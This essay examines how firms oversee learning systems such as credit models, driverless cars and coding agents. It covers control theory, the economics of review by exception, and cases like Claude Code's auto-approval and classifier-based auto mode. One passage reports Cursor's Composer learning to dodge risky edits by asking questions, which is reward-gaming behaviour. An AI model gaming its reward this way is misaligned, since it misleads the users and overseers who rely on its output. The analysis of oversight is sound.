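# Human control of learning systems in firms: does oversight become exceptional as the systems adapt?

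## What does it mean for a firm to control a learning system?

Banks, retailers, transport companies and software firms now let computer systems make many decisions that their employees used to make, such as whom to lend to, what to charge, what to stock and which code to run. Many of these are learning systems, meaning software whose decisions change as engineers or automatic processes fit it to new data. A learning system runs a core decision process when it handles a repeated decision on which the firm's income depends. The firm's control over such a system is the power to set its goal, see what it does, overrule it, stop it and undo its changes. Human oversight is the part of that control that people exercise while the system runs, by monitoring it and intervening.

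People disagree about whether oversight should shrink as these systems improve. Suppose a bank is considering a $20,000 loan to a bakery. A scoring system uses the bakery's accounts to estimate a 4 percent chance of default and recommends approval. A loan officer agrees, as with the last 500 recommendations. Some people would say that the officer's signature now adds only delay, and that the bank should save the officer for unusual cases. Others would say that the system will fail when applicants stop resembling those it learned from, and that an officer who has agreed 500 times in a row is in a poor position to notice. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "control", which covers several powers that the bank can hold or lose separately.

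### How a learning system changes

A bank that lends by fixed rules might refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income. Somebody wrote that rule, anybody can read it, and it gives the same answer until somebody rewrites it. With a learning system, engineers instead supply records of past loans and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its predictions fit the records, so nobody writes the rule that the system applies to applicants.

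Wodecki (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning landscape*, compares programming and training software to two ways of running a department. A manager who issues precise commands resembles a programmer, while one who teaches staff to work independently and improve resembles an engineer who trains a model. Neither commands nor programmed instructions cover situations that nobody foresaw. The comparison captures the second manager's loss of knowledge about how the work is done, but it is too generous to the software. Wodecki's most independent employees can even set their own goals in line with the organisation's vision, whereas a credit model is optimised for whatever measure its builders chose, even a bad one.

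The most familiar kind of change is periodic retraining, which Wodecki calls batch learning. Engineers train a model on all the data they have, test it, and put it into use "upon approval". When new data arrive, they repeat the cycle and replace the old model. At the bank, staff start the change and can compare the new model with the old one before it affects any borrower. Wodecki adds that a firm can automate the cycle and run it daily. The automated cycle includes a comparison only if someone builds one in.

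Live learning means updating a system from the results of its own decisions while it is in use. It usually relies on what Wodecki calls online learning, in which small batches of incoming data adjust the model a little at a time. A setting called the learning rate determines how much weight new data get relative to old. A higher rate makes the model adapt faster but also discard its history sooner. No employee starts the individual changes, and staff will see them only if they keep a record of successive versions. Live learning suits lending poorly because a loan may take a year or more to go bad. It works much better for software work, where a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within minutes.

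Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, collects users' responses to its Composer model, converts them into reward signals and uses these to adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers). It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are acceptable. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The supplier starts every change and sees the test results, while a customer firm mostly sees small changes in how the tool behaves from one day to the next.

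Composer also shows how easily a firm can misread a fall in its rate of review. Its programmers may check less because the system learned in use, because the supplier released a better version, or because they came to trust it. With Composer, the first two changes arrive in the same release, while trust can grow without any change in the software.

An agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can also change through the notes it stores. Anthropic documents a feature called auto memory in its coding agent, Claude Code, through which the agent writes notes for itself from users' corrections and preferences. The model's weights stay the same, but the text it reads at the start of a session changes. The feature is on by default in local sessions, and the agent chooses what to save. Of the three kinds of change, this is the easiest to inspect, because the notes are plain text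 that a user can read, edit or delete. But by default the notes are stored on each programmer's machine, so the employer may be unable to see what several hundred copies of the agent have each saved. The notes also do not bind the agent. Anthropic describes them as context rather than enforced configuration, and directs firms that need to block an action outright to separate controls that apply whatever the model decides.

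### The parts of control

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring, which includes measuring and rewarding performance. It calls initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". Fama and Jensen hypothesised that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions survive by separating management from control. The same concern applies to a scoring system, which bears none of the consequences of a bad loan.

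Under case-by-case approval, a person must agree to each decision before it takes effect, so the loan officer ratifies what the system initiates. Under review by exception, the system decides ordinary cases and escalates to people only those that it or another check flags as unusual or risky. Cockpit designers make a similar distinction between management by consent, where the automation waits for the pilot's agreement before certain steps, and management by exception, where it proceeds unless the pilot objects. Under review by exception, the system both initiates and ratifies the ordinary loan, a combination that Fama and Jensen expected large organisations to avoid. A bank can restore some separation by having people ratify broader decisions, such as the lending limits or each new version of the model.

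*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) distinguishes a temporary intervention, after which the automated process resumes, from an emergency stop and a lasting reconfiguration. An officer who rejects the bakery's loan, or relaxes a threshold for that one application, is making a temporary intervention. If an officer has to do so every day, the bank should, in Herrmann's view, reconfigure or replace the system. Designers therefore aim for a low rate of intervention, which is not by itself a sign of neglect.

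Monitoring can catch problems that approval misses. By tracking behaviour across many sessions, Cursor's staff once found that Composer was avoiding risky edits by asking users questions instead. A person approving edits one by one would have seen a series of reasonable questions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight works on aggregate results and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

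Two imaginary banks show how far the parts can separate.

| Part of control | Bank that gives up approval | Bank that keeps approval alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the goal | Its credit committee sets the acceptable loss rate | The supplier fixed the goal in training |
| Approving | The system grants ordinary loans | An officer signs every loan |
| Monitoring | Staff track defaults and refusals for each model version | The officer sees one score at a time |
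| Overriding | Officers can reverse a decision and record why | Officers must defend each departure to a superior |
| Stopping | Staff can switch to a simple rulebook the same day | No other way of scoring loans exists |
| Undoing | Staff can restore an old version and reopen affected cases | The supplier has withdrawn the old version |

Most people would say the first bank has more control, even though no human looked at the bakery's application. The second bank could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every loan.

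Writers define control differently, which causes confusion. Fama and Jensen separate it from management. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, treats control and management as one function and places oversight above it. Salgado-Criado then argues that whether a person or another machine should perform the oversight is a separate question to settle afterwards. This ordering is useful because a bank can ask whether its loans need checking without assuming that a loan officer should check them.

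### Formal and real authority

Economists have a standard description of the second bank's predicament. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior who lacks information does best to accept a subordinate's proposal, because an uninformed choice could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority, and an overloaded superior approves many poor projects.

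Their model makes this exact. A principal (the bank, in this case) can earn B from the project it would choose if it were informed. It becomes informed with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. The agent (the scoring system) is informed with probability e. When the agent's preferred project goes ahead, the principal earns on average a fraction α of B, so α measures how well their interests agree. The principal's expected payoff is

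E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers the cases in which the principal knows enough to choose, and the second covers those in which it accepts the agent's proposal. The principal should investigate until the marginal cost equals (1 − αe)B. Suppose the system is informed 95 percent of the time. If α is 0.5, being fully informed about a case is worth about 0.53B more to the principal than accepting the proposal. If α is 0.98, it is worth about 0.07B more. A sensible bank with a well-informed and well-aimed system will therefore look at few cases. If the bank is informed in one case out of ten, the system's proposal settles about 86 percent of all decisions, although the bank's legal right to refuse is unchanged.

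A model of bosses and subordinates fits software badly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole's agent puts in less effort when the boss interferes more. Interference does not demotivate a scoring system, but it might demotivate the person working with it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who must choose between giving the decision to an AI whose choices are closer to the principal's wishes and giving it to a human agent who needs a reason to study the case. When the principal wants the human to make that effort, the principal becomes more likely to leave the human in charge, and even to invest less in the AI's reliability.

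The other difficulty seems more serious. In the model, the principal knows α, and α is constant. A bank has to estimate how well its system's choices serve it, and retraining can change that. At an α of 0.98, accepting proposals unread is optimal. If α falls to 0.7 after an update, the bank should start reading proposals again, but it would discover the drop mainly by reading them.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement close to what many firms now want. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal evaluates afterwards and can halt the activity at a cost. In their example, the principal reverses a decision only when the stakes exceed the cost of reversal. Control after the event is therefore only as good as the firm's ability to reverse decisions cheaply. A bank can correct an overpriced loan with a refund, but it can do much less for a sound applicant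 whose bakery closed two months after the bank refused the loan.

Small procedural rules can also shift real authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of two offices that use the same AI to recommend how to allocate work. In one, staff may question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation is the default, and employees must justify any departure from it.

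Control can also move outside the firm. Park (2026) observes in *Behavioural feasible set* that a company which rents a language model for advice on decisions can write its own instructions but cannot alter the values that the supplier trained into the model. Managers stay accountable for decisions whose range the supplier has set. Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama on 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, to see whether legitimate changes of context could reverse the model's recommendation. Comparing Llama before and after the supplier's value training showed that the training itself made the model much less able to shift. Rewording the request may not help because, by Park's calculation, reversing a recommendation that a model gives 90 percent of the time requires a shift in its behaviour of at least 0.51 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions),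 and at 99.9 percent the minimum is 2.76. These findings apply less strongly to a bank that trains its own credit model, and Park's study excludes systems whose values the firm itself controls.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the bank's officers overruled 6 percent of recommendations three years ago and overrule 1 percent today. We can confirm from the bank's records that people intervene less often, because this only requires counting.

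Whether people are needed less depends on what would happen without them. That depends on how many wrong decisions remain, what share of them a reviewer stops (the catch rate) and how much each one costs. If the system's errors fall from 2,000 a year to 400 but the average error costs five times as much, the total at risk is unchanged. The override rate measures none of these factors. It would also have fallen to 1 percent if the officers had stopped reading the files.

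A firm has less control over a learning system when it has less power over it, including powers it hasn't used lately. A bank could test its control by telling its staff to halt the system, restore last quarter's version and list every applicant whose result would change. The staff might manage this in an hour even if the bank's officers never override the system, or the bank might find that only its supplier can do it even though its officers sign every loan.

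## Why would a firm review fewer decisions as its system improves?

A bank that can halt, overrule and reverse its scoring system still has to decide how much time its officers should give to individual loans. Managers faced the same question long before computers. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who advised factories on how to organise work, answered it in *Shop Management* (1903) with the exception principle. He describes a manager who initials or stamps a mass of papers and feels that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under the exception principle, the manager would receive only short summaries comparing results with past averages or standards, on which an assistant had already marked the exceptions, good and bad. He would then have more time to consider broad policy and to study the character and fitness of the important people under him.

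Taylor's summaries still covered every element of the business, so the manager could monitor all of it while approving very little. They included unusually good results as well as bad ones. A bank that shows its officers only the applications its system rates as risky gives them less oversight than Taylor recommended. They would not look into a branch whose recorded defaults halved in a month, which could reflect good lending or bad record-keeping.

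Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, looked ahead to 1985 in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's argument relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the tasks at which they are relatively best. A loan officer may be slightly better than the system at ordinary loans and much better at unusual ones. The bank then gains by giving the officer only the unusual ones, because ordinary loans would take time from the work where the officer adds most.

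Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground. Langlois judged in 2002 that the predictions in Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. He expected markets to push people into work that needs judgement amid ambiguity and surprise, and machines into well-structured tasks, because narrow machines would continue to make economic sense. His expectation about narrow machines has held up poorly. Many firms now rent general-purpose models, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites tests in which ChatGPT beat a model trained specifically on financial data at various financial tasks.

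A fixed list of human talents is therefore a weak basis for deciding what people should review. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, suggested instead that once the programming problems are solved, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences. For review, the economic part of that choice is a short calculation.

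### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the system's decision in a given case is wrong, and L the average loss from a wrong decision. If nobody reviews the case, the firm expects to lose pL. A review costs c, mostly in staff time, and the reviewer stops a share d of wrong decisions, which is the catch rate. With review, the firm expects to lose c + p(1 − d)L, because it pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when

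c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or more simply p·d·L > c.

The firm should therefore review a case when p is above c/(dL).

Here p is the chance that the decision was wrong by the bank's own standards, given what the bank could have found out at the time. This differs from the 4 percent chance of default in the bakery example, because a default does not prove that the approval was a mistake. A bank that makes many loans at 4 percent risk expects some defaults and charges enough interest to cover them.

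Suppose a lender handles 10,000 small consumer loans a month. A review costs $8, a wrong decision costs $400, and reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong decisions. Reviewing a loan therefore saves money on average when the chance of a wrong decision exceeds 8/(0.8 × 400), or 2.5 percent. At first, 30 percent of loans exceed this threshold, but the share falls to 8 percent after the system has learned from more loans. The lender's business then triples to 30,000 loans a month.

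| Stage | Cases a month | Share above 2.5% | Reviews | Cost of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | $24,000 |
| After learning | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | $6,400 |
| After volume triples | 30,000 | 8% | 2,400 | $19,200 |

The share of decisions that people review has fallen by almost three quarters, but the number they review has fallen by only a fifth. If volume had grown 3.75 times, they would be reviewing as many decisions as at the start. So a firm can truthfully report that human review has become exceptional while employing nearly as many reviewers as before.

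The number of unexamined errors can even rise. Suppose that cases below the threshold go wrong 1 percent of the time throughout. The lender begins with 7,000 unreviewed cases a month, which contain about 70 errors, and ends with 27,600, which contain about 276 errors and cost it $110,400. Every decision to skip a review was still correct by the rule, because reviewing those cases would have cost more than the errors did.

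Learning can also reduce reviews without making the system more accurate. Suppose the system makes 300 wrong decisions in 10,000 and doesn't indicate which they are. Every case then has a 3 percent chance of error, so the lender should review them all, spending $80,000 to prevent $96,000 of losses. Now suppose it learns to separate 1,000 doubtful cases, which contain 210 of the errors, from 9,000 safer ones, which contain the other 90. Reviewing only the doubtful cases costs $8,000 and prevents $67,200 of losses. The net gain from review rises from $16,000 to $59,200, although the system makes as many mistakes as before and 132 of them go uncorrected instead of 60. The case for review by exception therefore depends at least as much on how well the system can identify its doubtful decisions as on how often it is right.

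The threshold also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If wrongly approving the bakery's $20,000 loan would cost the bank $10,000, and a careful review costs $100, the bank should review such loans whenever p exceeds 1.25 percent, even though each review costs over twelve times as much as in the consumer example. As a system improves, a firm will tend to stop reviewing decisions first where mistakes cost little.

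Reviewers can also introduce errors, which strengthens the case for leaving decisions unreviewed. If the consumer lender's reviewers wrongly reverse 1 percent of the correct decisions they see, and each such reversal also costs $400, the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 3.7 percent.

The calculation gives the same answer whether p fell because the system learned in use or because its supplier released a better version. Growing trust alone does not change p, L or c, so it does not justify fewer reviews. If officers at the consumer lender stop reviewing cases with a 10 percent chance of error because the system now seems reliable, the lender saves $8 a case and loses $32.

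### The reject option

Engineers had solved nearly the same problem for pattern recognition, the field that sorts inputs such as images into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a system should decline to classify an input, which engineers call the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the cost-based form of the rule, in which the system abstains when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining. If every error costs L and every abstention costs c, the system should abstain when the probability of error, p, is above c/L. That threshold would be 2 percent for the consumer lender. The review rule gives 2.5 percent because the reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, which makes review less worthwhile. Chow's rule is the special case in which d equals 1, meaning that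 reviewers catch every error.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the number of cases sent to review changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.4 percent sends 1,000 more cases to review, each of them had about a 2.45 percent chance of error, so the accepted cases contain 24 or 25 fewer errors. Adding up the errors for each such step, from zero to the threshold, gives the total among the accepted cases. A firm could in principle work out how many unreviewed decisions were wrong without checking any of them, but only if the system's probabilities are right.

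### Passing hard problems upward

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano asked how a firm should organise itself when some people know more than others and the experts' time is scarce. In his model of knowledge hierarchies, less knowledgeable workers handle the common problems and pass the hard ones up. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his work at the top of such a hierarchy in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

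The version that Ide and Talamàs use makes the mechanism exact. Each worker meets a problem of unknown difficulty and solves a share z of such problems alone. The remaining share, 1 − z, goes to a "solver", who spends an amount of time h on each request whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. A solver with one unit of time is fully occupied by n workers when

h·n·(1 − z) = 1.

If each request takes 1 percent of a solver's time, the solver can answer 100 requests. One solver can then support about 333 workers who pass up 30 percent of their problems, or 1,250 who pass up 8 percent. The team grows 3.75 times, the same factor by which the lender's volume could grow before its reviewers were as busy as at the start. The model gives a reason to expect the share of escalated cases to fall while experts stay fully occupied, because firms give each expert more workers to support.

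*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveyed research using such models and reported that early empirical work had confirmed many of the models' main implications. This is moderate support at best for applying the idea to AI, because Garicano had started the line of research being surveyed, and the hierarchies economists had studied by then consisted of people.

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model by letting firms turn computing power into software agents that all have the same level of knowledge. They assume computing power is plentiful relative to human time, so some agents always work with no person above them, and the problems these agents can't solve stay unsolved. This goes further than review by exception, because every human expert is busy elsewhere and these agents have nobody to escalate a case to.

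How people's roles change depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, it takes over routine work and some people move up into problem-solving, as the exception view predicts. If it knows as much as a former solver, the least knowledgeable solvers return to routine work, the least knowledgeable workers escalate their hard problems to the AI, and each remaining human solver supports a larger team than before. In both cases, nobody who knows less than the AI works as a solver.

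Ide and Talamàs then compare this with AI that can only advise people. Total output is lower because some computing power sits idle for lack of people to advise. The least knowledgeable people earn more than they would if the AI could act alone, while the most knowledgeable earn less. Requiring a person to carry out every task would therefore reduce output and shift income towards those with less knowledge. A firm concerned only with output has a strong reason to let the system act.

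However, the argument depends on two simplifications. First, an agent in the model that fails to solve a problem produces nothing, whereas a bank that makes a bad loan loses money. If each failure lost nine times what a success earns, an unsupervised agent would make money only if it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Second, agents in the model recognise the problems they cannot solve, but a scoring system that is wrong about the bakery still produces a score that looks like any other.

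Comparative advantage protects a weaker worker only while the stronger one's time is scarce. In one extension of the model, Ide and Talamàs consider computing power so abundant that it exceeds the work available. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people specialise in problems that the AI cannot solve.

People may have more to contribute if knowledge comes in several kinds. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), each problem requires enough of two kinds of knowledge, and neither people nor AI need be ahead in both. Together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. The scoring system may find a pattern in ten years of the bakery's accounts, while the officer knows that the council is about to close the street. A bank may therefore have reason to consult an officer who makes worse decisions than the system on average, whereas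 in a model with one scale of knowledge, an officer who ranks below the system has nothing to add. The bank would then need to choose which cases to escalate by the kind of knowledge they require, which a single measure of the system's confidence may not reveal.

### One person, many kinds of case

In the knowledge hierarchy, a solver can support ever more agents without getting worse at the job. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, question this and ask what happens if a person's judgement gets worse as their span of control widens. They consider how cheaper prediction or more frequent complex situations would shift the boundary between decisions under human oversight and decisions where the machine has real authority.

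A reviewer's limited attention can make it sensible for a firm to leave some decisions to the system, even when human review would improve them. Suppose a bank officer oversees three kinds of loan, each with $100,000 a year in errors, and catches 70 percent of them, which saves $210,000. The bank then adds a fourth kind with the same losses. With four sets of warning signs to remember, the officer catches only half of the errors in each kind, which saves $200,000. Unless the bank can afford a second officer, it would do better to leave the fourth kind to the system, even though an officer who handled nothing else would save most of the $100,000.

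The same work also suggests what reviewers should look for. In its simplest model, the firm takes a safe action when it is uncertain. The machine sometimes removes the uncertainty, and in half of those cases the risky action is better. If the machine removes the uncertainty 20 percent of the time, the firm takes the risky action in 10 percent of cases. If the machine improves to 80 percent, the firm takes the risky action in 40 percent. A person who can spot hidden costs is useful when the firm is about to take a risk, so the improvement gives that person four times as many chances to help. A person who can spot hidden opportunities is useful when the firm is about to play safe, and those cases fall from 90 to 60 percent. For a bank, refusing a loan is usually the safe action. A better scoring system would lead it to lend more, and its officers would then be most useful for finding problems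 with loans that the system recommends approving.

### What the argument assumes

To apply the review rule, a firm must know p, but it has only an estimate, usually from the system under review. Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed all the classes and their probabilities were known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes, which did better on a set of remote-sensing images. A bank could set different thresholds for approvals and refusals, but it would first have to discover that its estimates were inaccurate.

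That discovery is difficult. If the consumer lender's system puts the chance of error at 1 percent in a group of cases where it is really 5 percent, the lender skips reviews that would each have saved a net $8. Its records show only that fewer cases crossed the threshold. A system that had become overconfident could reduce monthly reviews from 3,000 to 800 just as a better one would, and the lender could distinguish the two only by checking cases it had not reviewed.

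The rule also treats each case separately, which is reasonable if errors are independent. With 9,200 unreviewed loans a month and a 1 percent chance of error in each, independent errors would number between about 65 and 120 in almost every month, for an average monthly loss of $36,800. If there were instead a 1 percent chance each month that a faulty data feed made all 9,200 decisions wrong, the average loss would be the same, but the lender would lose $3.68 million in the month the feed failed, which a small lender might not survive. When errors share a cause, p·d·L also understates what a review is worth, because a reviewer who finds one wrong decision may uncover thousands of others.

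Perhaps the most convenient assumption is that the catch rate, d, stays constant. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, for instance because the reviewers were out of practice, the threshold would double to 5 percent, and a firm following the rule would review even fewer decisions. The firm could let its reviewers' skills decline and then cite the decline as a reason to use them less. It would have to add a term for the cost of keeping reviewers competent, because the rule doesn't include one.

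Finally, every estimate of p comes from past cases, just as Taylor's assistant marked exceptions against past averages. When conditions change, an application can be unusual in a way that the system can't recognise from its records. If a new tax will soon put half the town's bakeries out of business, the accounts of a bakery applying for a loan will look as sound as those of the bakeries that repaid their loans last year, and nothing in them will prompt the system to send the application to an officer.

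## How rare has human review become in practice?

Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, comes close to what the exception view predicts. In its third-quarter results, Upstart (2025) reported that 91 percent of its loans were fully automated. Few other firms publish such a direct measure. Waymo publishes the number of people on duty, Anthropic publishes how often programmers let its coding agent run without asking for approval, and most of what outsiders know about Amazon and Meta comes from journalists. These sources count different things as review, and review can be rare even when a system has not learned.

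### Lending

Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if no one at Upstart was involved between the first rate request and final funding, so a loan that a bank employee reviewed would still count. For car loans, the definition covers only the steps up to the borrower's signature. The percentage also covers only loans that borrowers took out. About one rate inquiry in five became a loan that quarter, so the measure leaves out roughly 1.65 million inquiries, including all those the software turned down.

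The people who handle the remaining 9 percent may not be judging credit. Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, told investors in the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that the company had automated away almost all the documents in personal loans. So a person who steps in may be checking a payslip while the software decides whether to lend and at what rate. Managers oversee the models at a higher level. In the summer of 2025, for example, the models tightened lending and managers let the change stand.

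The share also stayed at 91 percent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. By November 2025, Upstart's system could learn from records of 98 million repayment events, with about 105,000 more repayments due each day. If learning from repayments steadily reduced the need for people, the share should have risen. Perhaps the last 9 percent consists of cases that repayment records cannot help with, such as an applicant whose documents don't match. Or the mix of loans may have hidden a change, since Upstart's small loans, car loans and home loans were all growing fast and probably need different amounts of human work.

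Meanwhile, the number of loans that involved people more than doubled, even allowing for rounding in the 91 percent. It rose from about 16,900 (nine percent of 188,149) to about 38,500 a year later (nine percent of 428,056). Like the hypothetical consumer lender in the earlier example, Upstart used human review for a small share of its loans but a growing number of them.

More recent spending fits the same pattern. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, fee revenue was 45 percent higher than a year earlier and spending on customer operations, which include verifying borrowers and servicing loans, was 33 percent higher. Upstart is therefore earning more fees per dollar spent on these operations, though its total spending on them is still rising. The quality of a lender's loans can also change while its automation share holds steady. Upstart automated 91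 percent of its loans over the first nine months of 2024. The same filing corrects a list of quarters whose personal loans Upstart expects to fall short of their target returns, and the list includes the first of those three quarters but not the other two.

Home loans changed much faster. Upstart automatically approved fewer than 1 percent of them in June 2025, 10 percent in September and about 20 percent in October. These were mostly home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their house. Gu said the rise began with the launch of instant property valuations in June. Four months of repayments reveal little about a home loan, so learning in use can hardly explain a twentyfold increase. Upstart had released a better version with a new source of data. Even after an automatic approval, people may still have to check documents before the borrower gets the money,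 although Upstart has begun giving that work to AI as well.

### Driving

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's driving system is uncertain, it sends a question to an assistant and then uses or rejects the advice. A separate team within the 70 deals with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions.

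This escalation is unusual because the Waymo car still decides after it sends a question to an assistant, whereas a loan officer who receives the bakery's application from the scoring system makes the decision. The assistant therefore supplies information more than oversight, and a firm that copied only the staffing ratio would not get reviewers who can overrule the system.

The ratio is also a poor guide to how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides in that time, so the average ride can receive at most 1.8 minutes of human attention. If assistants are busy half the time and each question takes a minute, they answer about 350,000 questions a week, or nearly one per ride. If they are busy a tenth of the time and each question takes five minutes, they answer about 14,000, or one for every 28 rides.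 The same number of staff is therefore consistent with rates of help that differ by a factor of 25. Waymo also has to staff for days like the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many cars needed help at once.

A single date cannot show a trend, but companies testing driverless cars start with a person behind the wheel of each one. The ratio of people to cars fell sharply when Waymo removed that person. As far as outsiders can tell, Waymo did so because it judged successive versions of its software safe enough. The fall therefore seems to reflect better releases rather than a gradual decline in human attention, though attention could have declined without changing the ratio.

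### Retail orders and product reviews

Amazon reduced human review in its retail business much earlier, partly by instructing staff to do less of it. Software took over demand forecasts, stock orders and price negotiations from retail staff, as Spencer Soper reported for Bloomberg in 2018 and Alex Kantrowitz described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2020. Employees knew the programme as "Hands off the Wheel". Review meant that a manager checked what the system proposed to order or pay and changed it if it looked wrong. Many of the managers moved into jobs developing products and programmes.

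Retail ordering suits learning in use better than lending does, because a system can check its forecast of next week's sales against actual sales a week later. Amazon's forecasts therefore had ample opportunity to improve. But the programme's name was an order to employees, so overrides would have fallen somewhat even if the forecasts had stayed the same. Senior managers can decide that their staff should step in less, and this cause is separate from learning, better releases and growing trust. Both accounts rest largely on interviews with current and former employees, which are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

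Meta made a similar decision about product risk in 2025. That May, National Public Radio reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its assessments of whether new features could harm privacy or society. People had previously done nearly all of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision, with a list of risks and the requirements it must meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for novel and complex issues.

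That description matches review by exception almost word for word, and such review depends on who identifies the exceptions. Here, the team that wants to launch a feature supplies the answers that determine whether it looks novel. A loan applicant has a similar interest in looking ordinary, but a bank can check the application against accounts and credit records, whereas the product team may be the only people who know how the feature works. The 90 percent is also the upper limit of a plan, so it isn't comparable to Upstart's 91 percent, which was measured.

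### Programmers who stop approving

The most detailed figures are for software, and nearly all of them come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user's permission before running most commands, but users can switch on full auto-approval, which lets it proceed without asking. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions. According to a blog summary, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 or more used it in over 40 percent.

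The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users (a turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user). More interruptions are consistent with fewer approvals, because someone who approves each command can simply refuse the next request, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it when it goes wrong. Oversight among experienced users therefore fell when measured by approvals but rose when measured by interruptions.

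Growing trust seems the natural explanation for the higher rate of auto-approval among experienced users, and there is some evidence for it. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and Pinkston (2026) reports that the growth was smooth. If better models had caused it, one would expect jumps when Anthropic released them. However, some cautious users may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the rate of auto-approval among the rest even if nobody became more trusting.

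Among Anthropic's own engineers, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell about 40 percent, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The software improved, but the engineers also had five more months to get used to it, and either change would be expected to reduce interventions. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give experienced users an old model, or new users the latest one, and compare how often each group intervenes.

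By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had set it to run commands without asking for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Nearly half of command-line users had written standing permissions, almost all of them broad enough to let Claude Code run more or less any command, and that proportion was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

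Some of this may be fatigue rather than trust. A programmer who answers a hundred requests a day might write a standing permission because the requests are tiresome, without having concluded that the agent is reliable. In the review rule, fatigue raises the cost of a review, c, which justifies reviewing fewer harmless commands but not granting a permission that also covers deleting a database. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they could be demanding when a review was worthwhile. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands do. Still, a plan governs many commands, and rejecting a bad one early takes little effort.

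Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier (a separate model that judges whether actions are acceptable) checks each action in place of the user. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Enterprise customers kept the choice for the time being, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Anthropic justified the change partly with a test in which the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

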